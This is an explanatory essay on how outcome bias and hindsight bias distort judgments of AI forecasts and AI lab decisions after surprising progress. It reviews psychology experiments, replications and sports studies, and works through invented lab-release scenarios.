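# Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias in Judging AI Safety Predictions and Decisions After Surprising AI Progress

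## What are outcome bias and hindsight bias, and why do they matter when AI surprises people?

Outcome bias and hindsight bias are errors people make when they judge a past decision or prediction after learning how things turned out. Outcome bias makes them rate a decision as better or worse because of its result, while hindsight bias makes them overestimate how predictable that result was. Psychologists have documented both in studies of medical choices, lawsuits, elections and gambles. Both now matter for AI safety because AI systems have done several things years before most forecasters expected, and after each surprise people revise their opinions of those who made predictions and decisions beforehand.

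On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it by working with the company's model Claude. Just before the announcement, forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines people's predictions, pointed to a proof in about 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

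A forecaster might have expected such a proof by the end of 2026, and a lab might have spent the year tightening its security because its staff thought models were about to become this capable. Should the proof raise our opinion of them, and by how much? Some credit seems fair, since someone who saw this coming may well understand AI better than those who did not. But someone who predicts such a proof every year will also be right in the year it happens.

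The proof is a clear case of a capability surprise, meaning an AI result to which most recorded forecasts had given a low probability or a much later date. In July the Metaculus forecast was still in the 2040s. In November 2025 the site showed December 2059, from 21 forecasters, next to isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020). Mowshowitz cautions that many people on the site do not keep their numbers up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran the 17 million lines of computer-readable proof through several checking programs and found every step valid.

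### Two different errors

Hindsight bias occurs when people who know an outcome overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was, or how strongly they had expected it. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a voter who thinks in August 2008 that Barack Obama has a 60% chance of becoming president. After Obama wins in November, the voter concludes that the chance in August was at least 80%. People may also misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"), come to see the event as inevitable ("It had to happen"), or credit themselves with foresight ("I knew it would happen").

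Reactions to the Riemann proof show how hard it is to tell these biases from real foresight. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote about the news on his blog that day, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, and within minutes a reader replied that it had been "very predictable". The reader cited confident earlier messages on the same blog and a penny bet about whether the problem would be solved by the end of 2027. Old messages are the right evidence to cite because anyone can look them up, but a penny bet shows which side a person took and very little about how sure they were. Aaronson remembered more doubt. When someone at dinner the evening before wondered whether a proof was still several years off, he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. But he recorded that memory the next day, when he already knew of the proof.

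Outcome bias means rating a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, when the outcome adds nothing relevant to what the rater already knows about the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988) point out in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that outcomes are often informative, so a study cannot establish the bias just by showing that people take them into account. The researcher has to tell the rater everything relevant that the decision maker knew, then test whether the outcome still changes the rating.

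Either bias can occur without the other, as an invented example shows. A lab's testers estimate a 10% chance that criminals will use its new model in a serious cyberattack within six months of release. The lab's directors value the benefits of release at 10 units, whether or not an attack happens, and the harm of an attack at 50. The expected value of release is therefore 10 − 0.10 × 50 = 5 units, and release stays worthwhile as long as the chance of an attack is below 20%. The directors release the model, and the attack happens. An auditor, a journalist and a senator each read the complete file, so they know everything the directors knew, and they share the directors' values.

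The auditor accepts the 10% figure and would have given the same one, so this shows no hindsight bias. But the auditor calls the release a bad decision, and would have called it a good one if the six months had passed without incident, which is outcome bias.

The journalist decides, solely because the attack took place, that the chance must have been 15%. This is hindsight bias. But 15% is below 20%, so the journalist still calls the release sound.

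The senator thinks anyone could have seen a 40% chance. At 40%, the release is worth 10 − 0.40 × 50 = −10 units, so the senator condemns it. The arithmetic is correct, but the 40% is inflated. Because people got hurt, the senator also judges the directors more harshly than a value of −10 units would justify.

The senator's verdict combines both errors. Baron and Hershey describe two ways that knowing an outcome can change how people rate a decision. It can make the outcome seem more probable, which then changes the rating, or it can change the rating directly. They held the probabilities fixed in their own studies to isolate the direct effect, and noted that in real life the two effects could add up to more distortion than either causes alone. Kneer and Skoczeń have since found both effects in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. Harmful outcomes made an accident seem more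 probable, and so made the person behind it seem more negligent and blameworthy, while the punishment people wanted also depended on the harm itself.

The distinction matters in practice because a written forecast can limit hindsight bias without removing outcome bias. If the senator could be held to the testers' written estimate of 10%, hindsight could no longer increase blame by inflating the probability. The auditor accepted the 10% estimate throughout and still blamed the directors because of the outcome.

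### Who knew what

Outsiders who judge an AI lab almost never have all the relevant information. Baron and Hershey sort information about a decision by who has it. Actor information is what the decision maker knew at the time but the later judge does not, such as a lab's unpublished test results. Judge information is what the judge knows but the decision maker did not, above all the outcome. Joint information is what both know.

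An example from mathematics shows how much judging a forecast can depend on actor information. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone selected for an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments). One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. Mayland gave a 2% chance for 2027. The question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, and the institute's rules require two years to pass after publication. Mayland had read the rules and put the chance near zero for that reason. A proof from November 2026 cannot meet the two-year condition before late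 2028, so the 2% still looks like a good forecast. The number looks absurd to a critic who knows about the proof but not Mayland's reason, which is the information the critic needs to judge his thinking.

When people don't know what a decision maker knew, the outcome can legitimately stand in for some of that information. Someone who knows only that a release ended badly may reasonably suspect that the lab had seen signs of danger. Baron and Hershey accept this kind of inference, and even allow that a person who knows only about a bad outcome can start from the hypothesis that somebody decided badly. That suspicion should weaken as the lab opens its files and they show that it decided sensibly. If the suspicion stays as strong as before, the person is giving the outcome too much weight.

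Roese and Vohs separate hindsight bias from ordinary learning by whether people apply new knowledge to present and future choices or to what somebody should have known in the past. In the week of the Riemann proof, traders on prediction markets raised the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. (P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he also thinks 5% had been too low. Even if the traders overreacted, they showed neither outcome bias nor hindsight bias, because they were changing their minds about the future. A trader who then said that 50% had been the obvious price all along would be showing hindsight bias.

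### Good reasoning with bad results, and the reverse

Chance affects how decisions turn out, so good and bad reasoning can each end well or badly. Amstat News (2026), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, calls a good decision that ends well a "deserved win", a good decision that ends badly a "bad beat" (a poker term for losing with a strong hand), and a bad decision that ends well "dumb luck". A "deserved loss", a bad decision that ends badly, completes the set. The examples below are invented.

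| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reasoning** | Deserved win: a forecaster studies three years of test scores, gives a 75% chance that a model will pass a hard programming exam by June, and it passes in May. | Bad beat: a lab tests a model for months, finds a 2% risk of serious misuse, adds monitoring and releases it. The misuse happens anyway. |
| **Bad reasoning** | Dumb luck: a lab skips its safety tests to beat a rival to market, and nobody happens to misuse the model. | Deserved loss: a lab skips the same tests, and within a week criminals are using the model to break into hospitals. |

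An observer who sees only results will treat the careful lab in the table like the careless one whose model ended up in the hospitals, and will praise the lab that skipped its tests and caused no harm. The second mistake is probably more dangerous for AI safety, because the harmless result gives that lab a reason to skip tests again and gives its competitors a reason to skip theirs.

In practice, observers have to judge for themselves whether the reasoning was good. Amstat News compares the reasoning to a statistical model's prediction and luck to the residual, the gap between the prediction and what then happened. The comparison is useful, but a residual can also come from a faulty method, which is a better explanation than bad luck when errors fall mostly on one side. Recent errors about AI have mostly been underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone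 underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. Bad luck is not a good explanation for all of that error.

### Forecasts, claims about danger, and decisions

After a surprise in AI, people tend to give general credit to whoever "got AI right". But they may be judging a forecast of what AI will be able to do, a claim about how dangerous it is, or a decision such as releasing, restricting or delaying a model. The same event provides different evidence about each.

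A capability forecast is the easiest to check because the event either happens by the stated date or doesn't, and the result can be compared with the probability the forecaster gave. In *Hindsight bias*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) says the test of a model of the world is how much probability it assigned to what actually happened. For 2030, Mayland put the chance of an AI-assisted solution to a Millennium problem at 40%, while the typical expert and the typical superforecaster on the same panel said about 20%. If the institute recognises a solution in time, that will be evidence in Mayland's favour, but only at two to one. The reasons for the forecasts also matter. The largest influence on Mayland's forecast was a public remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving such a problem. Mayland suspected that the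 others had given the remark less weight or had lowered their forecasts because of the institute's prize rules. If the rules were the reason, the gap would partly reflect different views about them, and Mayland should get less credit for understanding AI.

Claims about danger are usually about a different event from the one people can see. The Riemann proof prompted such claims at once, and Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) mentions people who wondered whether the proof was the beginning of superintelligence. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, responded that people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI. He then argued that the methods behind the proof should carry over to anything one can definitely test, including the work of making AI better at making AI. Naming the sign in advance has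 some value because it means nobody picked it after seeing the result, but it doesn't establish what the sign predicts. The proof confirms that AI can do this kind of mathematics. Separate evidence is needed to show whether the methods carry over to AI research, and whether people would lose control if they did.

Decisions are even harder to judge by their results, because nobody sees what the other choice would have led to. Suppose a lab delays a model for three months out of fear that it will help hackers, and the three months after its release are quiet. The quiet could mean that the delay gave companies time to repair their software, or that the model was harmless and the lab kept a useful product from its customers for nothing. A decision also depends on how much the people who made it cared about each possible result, and Baron and Hershey note that nobody can learn this from the outcome.

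When a decision ends badly, there was often a warning that somebody ignored. Yudkowsky gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal stiffened in the cold. Engineers had seen signs of trouble with the seals. But without hindsight, NASA could have prevented the disaster only by acting on every warning that looked equally serious at the time, which would have cost far more than fixing one seal. So a reviewer who finds an alarming memo in an AI lab's files after an accident should also find out how many equally alarming memos the lab received that year, and what it would have cost to act on them all. The lab may still be at fault, particularly if it received only three.

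## How strongly does a result change people's rating of the decision behind it?

People rate the same decision lower when it ends badly, even if they know exactly what risk the decision maker was taking. In the experiments below, the difference between ratings after good and bad results ranges from about a twentieth to almost a quarter of the rating scale. The size of the difference depends on the task, and probably on whether each person sees one result or both.

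### The first experiments

In the best-known test, Baron and Hershey gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania a story about heart surgery. A 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His doctor decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

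The students rated the doctor's decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) through 0 (both choices equally good) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their instructions were to judge the quality of the thinking. On average they rated the decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05, or about as good as the alternative, when he died. The questionnaire had seven such pairs of cases, identical except for the result, and the successes scored 0.70 points higher on average.

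The students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of the pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. They rated the failure higher in 9% of the pairs.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether a decision's result should affect its rating. Seven said it should not and one was unsure, yet the seven still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but their ratings differed by 0.29 to 1.43 points depending on the result. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people who feel sure they have set an outcome aside may still be influenced by it.

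A death could reasonably count against the doctor if it were evidence of poor surgical skill. So in a later experiment with 29 students, Baron and Hershey explained that hospital staff carried out the operation, that the doctor had no control over who did it, and that nobody could have learned anything more beforehand. They also excluded the ratings of anyone who thought the result should count. Decisions that led to success were still rated 2.90 points higher than those that led to failure on a scale from −30 to 30, compared with gaps of 3.5 to 5 points in an earlier experiment without these instructions. The students also expected the doctors whose decisions had turned out well to be more competent in future, by 3.41 points on a scale of 0 to 100. That difference is small, but a lucky forecast may similarly improve a forecaster's reputation, which is also a prediction about how good their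 next forecast will be.

Baron and Hershey also used gambles, because a fair roulette wheel, unlike a medical story, leaves almost no doubt about what the decision-maker knew. In one, a man can have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On the same scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. When he took the $200, students also learned whether the gamble would have won. They rated his decision at 15.1 if it would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Across all the gambles, the result of the chosen option moved ratings by 9.91 points and the result of the rejected option moved them by 5.03.

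Similarly, if one AI lab holds a model back and a rival releases a comparable one without harm, the first lab could look overcautious. Some of that reaction would be justified, because the rival's experience is evidence about the risk. But the students reacted to how the rejected gamble turned out, even though one spin of a fair wheel is no evidence about the odds.

Baron and Hershey's last experiment included decisions whose results didn't match the quality of the reasoning. They asked 111 students in a class on thinking and decision making to imagine a partner who chooses which of two decks to draw from, winning $20 for each of them if the card is red. The ordinary deck is half red, and nobody knows the mix in the mystery deck. In one version, the partner draws red from the mystery deck, then switches to the ordinary deck and wins again. The switch was a mistake, because drawing red is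 a reason to think the mystery deck has more red cards than the ordinary one. In another, the partner draws black from the mystery deck, sensibly switches, and loses again.

The students trusted the lucky partner more, even though the unlucky one had reasoned better. Of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let that partner make their next choices and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

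### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) tested the bypass story again with 692 people online. They registered their main hypotheses and analyses in advance. Each participant read only one version, whereas the original students had rated all of them. Both studies also included versions in which the patient made the decision.

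| Who decided, and study | Operation succeeded | Operation failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Doctor, Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Patient, Baron and Hershey | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Patient, Aiyer and colleagues | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Aiyer and colleagues express the gaps in average ratings as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. For the doctor's decision, a gap of 1.36 points and a standard deviation of about 1.25 give a d of 1.1. For the patient's decision, d is 0.77. Suppose one person is picked at random from the group that read about a success and another from the group that read about a failure. If ratings followed a bell curve, the first person would give the higher rating about 78% of the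 time at a d of 1.1, and 71% of the time at 0.77. If the result had no effect on ratings, the figure would be 50%.

The gaps are about half a point wider than in 1988. One likely reason is that people who rate both versions can see that only the ending differs and can remember and repeat their first answer, while people who read one version have nothing to compare it with. But the participants were also online workers instead of students, and before rating the decision they had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded, which may have drawn their attention to the result. Neither study had a group that rated the decision without hearing the result, so they can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

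People who judge an AI lab's release usually see only one outcome, as the replication's participants did. If the release ends badly, they never see the same release end well.

Aiyer and colleagues also found a d of 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count. This estimate comes from only 44 participants and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 1.08. (The paper's discussion section mistakenly describes these 44 as the people who thought outcomes were important.) Most of the others thought outcomes should count, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. So most participants were not violating their own standards when they rated the decision lower after a failed operation. They may have thought that a good decision is partly one that works. But they answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been justifying their ratings.

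### Judgments with money or jobs at stake

People might take more care when their judgment has consequences than when they are only rating a story. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, tested this with real money. One player, the agent, could pay to improve another player's chance of winning a prize. The second player saw exactly how much effort the agent had made and whether the prize had been won, and could then pay to punish the agent. Players punished bad luck as heavily as they would have punished a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that is the distance from the average down to the lowest 8%.

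Learning the result also made players pay less attention to the agent's effort. They responded to effort twice as strongly when they had to decide on the punishment before seeing the result. Brownback and Kuhn then let outsiders with no stake in the prize punish the agent, and the outsiders punished bad luck just as heavily. An independent reviewer of an AI lab may therefore show outcome bias even without a conflict of interest.

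Sport offers evidence about professionals because some results depend almost entirely on chance. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015), the economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joe Price studied what coaches in the NBA, the top American basketball league, do after close games. Teams that win by one point are about as good as teams that lose by one, with nearly identical records over the five games before and after. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price writes that across more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

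*“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, a news article from the economists' university, Brigham Young University, gives different figures. According to the article, coaches changed the line-up after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, which would be an increase of about 33%. In both accounts, coaches made changes more often after narrow losses, and the university adds that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

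The effect looks much smaller when the economists isolate a single piece of luck, the opponents' free-throw shooting, which a coach can't control. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The larger reaction to a narrow loss may come partly from fans and owners wanting a change after a defeat, whatever the coach thinks of the old line-up. The pattern is solid. *Replication* (2023), by Meier and colleagues, found it again in the NBA, women's and college basketball, and American football, although it had weakened over time in some cases.

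Gauriot and Page (*Fooled by Performance Randomness*, 2019) studied footballers whose shots hit the goalpost, where a tiny difference decides whether the ball goes in. The sample contained more than 13,000 such shots, according to their article for The Conversation. Scorers and non-scorers had performed about equally well on average, according to Page's university (University of Technology Sydney, 2019). Yet the scorers got more playing time in the next match and higher ratings from journalists and fans. Their advantage was largest when the goal decided the match, and when the player was still building a reputation.

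People can also lose their jobs because of bad luck. In *Outcome Bias Under Pressure*, Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues (2024) measured football coaches' luck by counting injuries to key players on opposing teams, which help a coach but aren't his doing. Clubs in Europe's five biggest leagues were more likely to dismiss coaches who had been unlucky, particularly when the team was falling short of its targets. An AI company's board would be under similar pressure if it had to decide whether to keep an executive the week after an accident.

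Some professionals do seem to avoid the bias. In the same five leagues, van Ours (2025), in *Good Vibrations*, found that recent results added almost nothing to bookmakers' odds in predicting the next match. In four of the leagues, however, attendance depended on a team's recent results even after he accounted for how well it had played. This could reflect outcome bias among fans, but they may simply enjoy watching a winning side, so attendance is weaker evidence of misjudgment than a rating would be. Van Ours also cites conflicting evidence on betting from *When the league table lies* (2024), which concluded that outcome bias can distort market prices and make lucky teams look better than they are.

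### Why people do it

Baron and Hershey suggest that people overapply a useful rule, that a bad result is a sign of a bad decision. Some students in their experiment defended the rule even though they had all the relevant facts. This explanation is plausible and fits the other findings, but it rests mostly on what people wrote afterwards.

The bias may also arise because a result draws attention to the arguments that fit it. After a patient dies in surgery, for example, the risk of death may seem a stronger reason not to have operated. To test this, Baron and Hershey asked 41 students how important they found reasons for and against each choice. When a doctor had chosen surgery, a good result made the reasons for surgery seem more important. They found no clear shift when the patient had chosen, or in cases about a cancer test. In the gambles, the importance students gave to the reasons changed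 with the result of the chosen option, but not clearly with the result of the rejected one. Ratings of the decisions changed in all of these cases, so attention can explain only part of the bias.

People may also treat luck as part of someone's character. One of Baron and Hershey's students wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Brownback and Kuhn found firmer evidence when they showed outsiders a single round of their game and rewarded them for accurately guessing the agent's average effort over all rounds. Bad luck lowered the guesses as much as a 0.25 standard deviation drop in effort would have. Its effect on punishment was equivalent to a drop of 1.4 standard deviations, which suggests that these beliefs are only part of why people punish bad luck.

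In the same experiments, two simpler explanations probably aren't enough. Disappointment can't account for the punishments by outsiders, who had lost nothing. A wish to even out the winnings can't account for them either, because the outsiders earned less than half as much as the agents and had to spend their own money to punish.

Aiyer and colleagues tested three further explanations. Participants' views on whether outcomes should count did not explain the bias, and neither did their views on how responsible the decision maker was. Their beliefs about whether most people would have made the same choice explained about 15% of it. That analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

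A result can change people's rating of a decision even when the decision didn't affect the result. Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, asked 403 people to imagine spending $10 on ten extra tickets in a 100-ticket raffle for a $200 gift card. The extra tickets were a good buy because they were worth $20 on average. In one version, the buyer wins with a ticket they already had. In the other, someone else has the winning ticket. The extra tickets made no difference in either version, but people rated the purchase 4.59 out of 7 after the win and 3.18 after the loss.

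Lewis and Simmons argue that people expect to feel this way and choose accordingly. Students in their lab could do a dull typing task to improve their chance of winning a prize. They were more willing to do it when it raised their chance from 85% to 97% than from 3% to 15%, though both are increases of 12 percentage points. If people in AI labs behave similarly, they may put too little work into precautions for projects that will probably go wrong anyway, even where that work would reduce the risk as much as it would for projects likely to go well.

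### How much of this applies to experts judging AI?

None of these studies concerns AI forecasts or the decisions of AI labs, so their numbers don't measure the size of the effect in those cases. The direction is probably the same, because the effect appears among students, online workers, coaches, journalists and club boards. Scientific training may not prevent it. Aiyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which peer reviewers received two versions of an invented paper, identical except for the results, and more often recommended the one with positive results. They also mention research suggesting that seniority weakens outcome bias in medicine, so experience may help somewhat.

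AI experts are probably more like the club boards than the bookmakers in the feedback and penalties they face. Bookmakers price thousands of matches, learn the result within days and lose money when they are wrong. Someone who judges AI labs sees a handful of major releases and accidents, and seldom faces consequences for misjudging the labs.

The most important difference is that experts on AI don't agree on the probabilities. Baron and Hershey told their students that the operation killed 8% of patients, but nobody knows the true chance that a new model will cause serious harm. One of their experiments came a little closer to this situation by telling students, in some cases, that one hospital study put the risk of death at 12% and another at 4%, with no reason to trust either more. The effect of the result did not differ significantly from its effect in cases with a single figure of 8%.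 But this uncertainty was mild compared with the disagreements about AI.

When there is no agreed probability of an accident, hindsight bias can add to outcome bias, so an accident probably affects ratings more than the outcomes in these experiments did. The bias is also harder to prove, because an observer can reply that the accident really did show that the lab's estimate was too low.

The invented lab in the previous section estimated a 10% chance of a serious cyberattack, and releasing its model was the right decision if the chance was below 20%. Suppose outside experts had given estimates from 1% to 30%. If an attack follows, a critic can cite the 30% estimate and call the release reckless, and if six months pass without one, a supporter can cite the 1% estimate and call the lab's worries exaggerated. Because experts gave both estimates beforehand, neither person has to admit choosing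 one because of the result.

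## Does a surprising event make people think they saw it coming?

After most events, people remember having expected the outcome more than they did. A very surprising event sometimes has the opposite effect and leaves them insisting that nobody could have known. Which reaction they have seems to depend mostly on whether they find an explanation for what happened. Some people remember their forecast as better than it was and still call the event unforeseeable.

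### Two ways to measure hindsight bias

Psychologists mostly use two designs to study hindsight bias. In the memory design, people make a forecast, learn what happened, and then try to recall their forecast. In the hypothetical design, one group judges how likely an outcome was without knowing what happened, while another group learns the outcome and tries to answer as if they didn't know it. The memory design is better for judging an individual, because there is a record to check. The hypothetical design also works for people who never made a forecast, which probably includes most people with opinions about AI. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the bias with both designs in a single experiment.

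The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began this research as a doctoral student. For *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975), he gave students a 150-word passage about the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them, and the older British commanders were used to fighting on plains. One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence giving the war's outcome, which was different for each group. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

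| Ending | Average estimate, no ending given | Average estimate, told this ending was true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The estimates in the last column add up to 171%, although the war could end in only one of these ways. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24, people rated an ending as more likely when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told an ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the odds tended to grow by a larger factor for endings that had seemed less likely.

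The students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage was, from 1 to 7. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. In one set of groups, students who thought the British had won gave it 5.78 on average, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. After an AI breakthrough, people may similarly come to see a lab director's old optimistic remark as the decisive clue and a failed test from the same month as a minor detail.

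This first experiment doesn't prove that the students made a mistake. As Fischhoff points out, a Gurkha victory is some evidence that the Gurkhas' chances had been good, and the philosopher Kevin Dorst has argued that part of the hindsight shift is rational. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. They still rated the reported endings 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know the ending. In a third experiment, he asked students to guess how others who had not known the ending had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not. Even if the students had reasonably learned something from the ending, the people whose answers they were guessing could not have used it.

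A shift of this size could change someone's verdict on an AI lab. In the invented example of the lab that estimated a 10% chance of a serious cyberattack, releasing the model was worthwhile if the chance was below 20%. Adding Fischhoff's average of 10.8 points raises the estimate to 20.8%, which makes the release look like a mistake. Doubling the odds instead raises it to about 18%, which would leave the release just acceptable.

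### Remembering one's own forecast

Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested how well people remember their own predictions in *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974). Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, they asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their original estimates.

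For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly recalled higher probabilities than they had given. The proportion was 67% two weeks after the forecast and 84% three to six months after it. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% mostly recalled lower probabilities, which is not clearly different from chance.

Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers. On that line, someone who had given an event a 30% chance would remember giving it about 65% if they thought it had happened, and about 26% if they thought it had not. The estimate is rough because some of the data points come from five or fewer answers. But it suggests that memory may be least reliable for the forecasts that matter most after a capability surprise, which are those that gave a low probability to something that then happened.

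The students believed that 10% of the events they had originally given a 0% chance had happened. In their recalled forecasts, such misses had almost disappeared. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that people who forget their surprises have no reason to change how they forecast. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50% may decide to prepare better for events with a 50% chance, and will then be unprepared for the next event they put at 30%.

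The delay in this study ran from the forecast to the recall, and some students with a long delay answered only days after a trip ended. Someone who made an AI forecast in January may therefore have forgotten most of it when the result arrives in November. In three experiments with 500 people in total, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues found that people selectively forgot their unsuccessful guesses even within minutes, without noticing. They reconstructed past decisions partly from what they would decide now.

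### How large is the bias?

Averaged over many studies, hindsight bias is small to moderate. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of r = .17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. The two results are close, since an r of .17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35. At a d of 0.39, if one person who knows the outcome and one who doesn't are picked at random, the one who knows would rate it as more likely about 61% of the time.

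Both reviews found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for other material. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, and smaller effects for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. AI surprises are real events that people care about, so an average that includes almanac questions may overstate the effect for them. Publication bias may also have raised the average, since 83 of the 95 studies were published and studies that find no effect are often harder to publish.

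Even a small hindsight bias can matter when a decision is close. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias might change no one's decision in some situations and the decisions of up to about a quarter of people in others. Their review also found less bias among experts, but Roese and Vohs point out that the later review, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias. Knowing a lot about AI may therefore do little to protect people from hindsight bias.

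Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had conflicting results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated it closely with 890 people and found the bias. The average d was 0.60, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in the replication atlas run by the research group FORRT. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, they got a d of 0.12. The interval, from 0.07 to 0.37, excludes zero, which hints at a small effect.

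FORRT lists a second failed replication, by Pinto in 2024. Like Seda and colleagues, Pinto studied depressive symptoms, so the two failures may not be independent. The existence of the bias is not in much doubt, because it also appears in the memory design and with many other materials. But its size in short stories about unfamiliar events is less certain than its fame suggests, so Fischhoff's 10.8 points should not serve as a standard correction.

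In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff still thinks that people fail to notice how much an event has changed their picture of the world, and therefore experience few of the complete surprises that might make them question their judgment. He adds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

### "I said so", "I could have known" and "it had to happen"

The three forms of hindsight bias (memory distortion, felt foreseeability and felt inevitability) need not move together, or even in the same direction.

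In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, Groß and Bayen (2021) measured all three in 46 younger adults (average age about 22) and 45 older adults (about 73). Participants listened to 16 stories about everyday events, such as a dentist appointment, without the endings. They rated how well they expected each story to turn out, whether they knew what would happen and whether the outcome was already settled. About 10 to 15 minutes later, they heard the endings, recalled their expectations and answered the other two questions again.

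On scales from 0 to 100, people's recalled expectations moved 7.2 points towards the ending, but their sense that it was foreseeable fell by 12.6 points and their sense that it was inevitable fell by 8.5. The older adults' memories shifted more than the younger adults', while the two groups hardly differed in the other ratings.

Some of the fall may have been reasonable. The participants had expected the stories to end well, but half the stories ended badly, so many people had good reason to admit they hadn't known what would happen. Groß and Bayen also note that the stories didn't explain their endings, which may have made the endings harder to see as inevitable.

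In *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19* (2022), Giroux, Derksen and colleagues asked Canadians and Americans in the summer of 2020 to estimate future COVID-19 cases and deaths in six countries. Eight to ten weeks later, 175 of them saw the actual figures and tried to recall their estimates. The recalled numbers were closer to the truth than the original ones (Cohen's d for repeated measurements = 0.60). Because of a programming error, participants saw the true figure for every question, so this experiment can't separate the effect of seeing it from other changes in memory. In a second experiment, new participants saw the figures and tried to answer as a peer would have two months earlier. Their answers were also closer to the truth than those people had actually given at that time (d = 0.47).

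Yet participants in both experiments rated the pandemic as unforeseeable on average. In the first experiment, their average rating rose only from −1.21 to −1.04 over the two months, on a scale from −3.5 to 3.5. Giroux and colleagues found almost no relationship between the size of a person's memory error and the change in how foreseeable or inevitable the pandemic felt to that person. But participants gave all the foreseeability ratings after the pandemic had begun, so nobody knows what they would have said in 2019.

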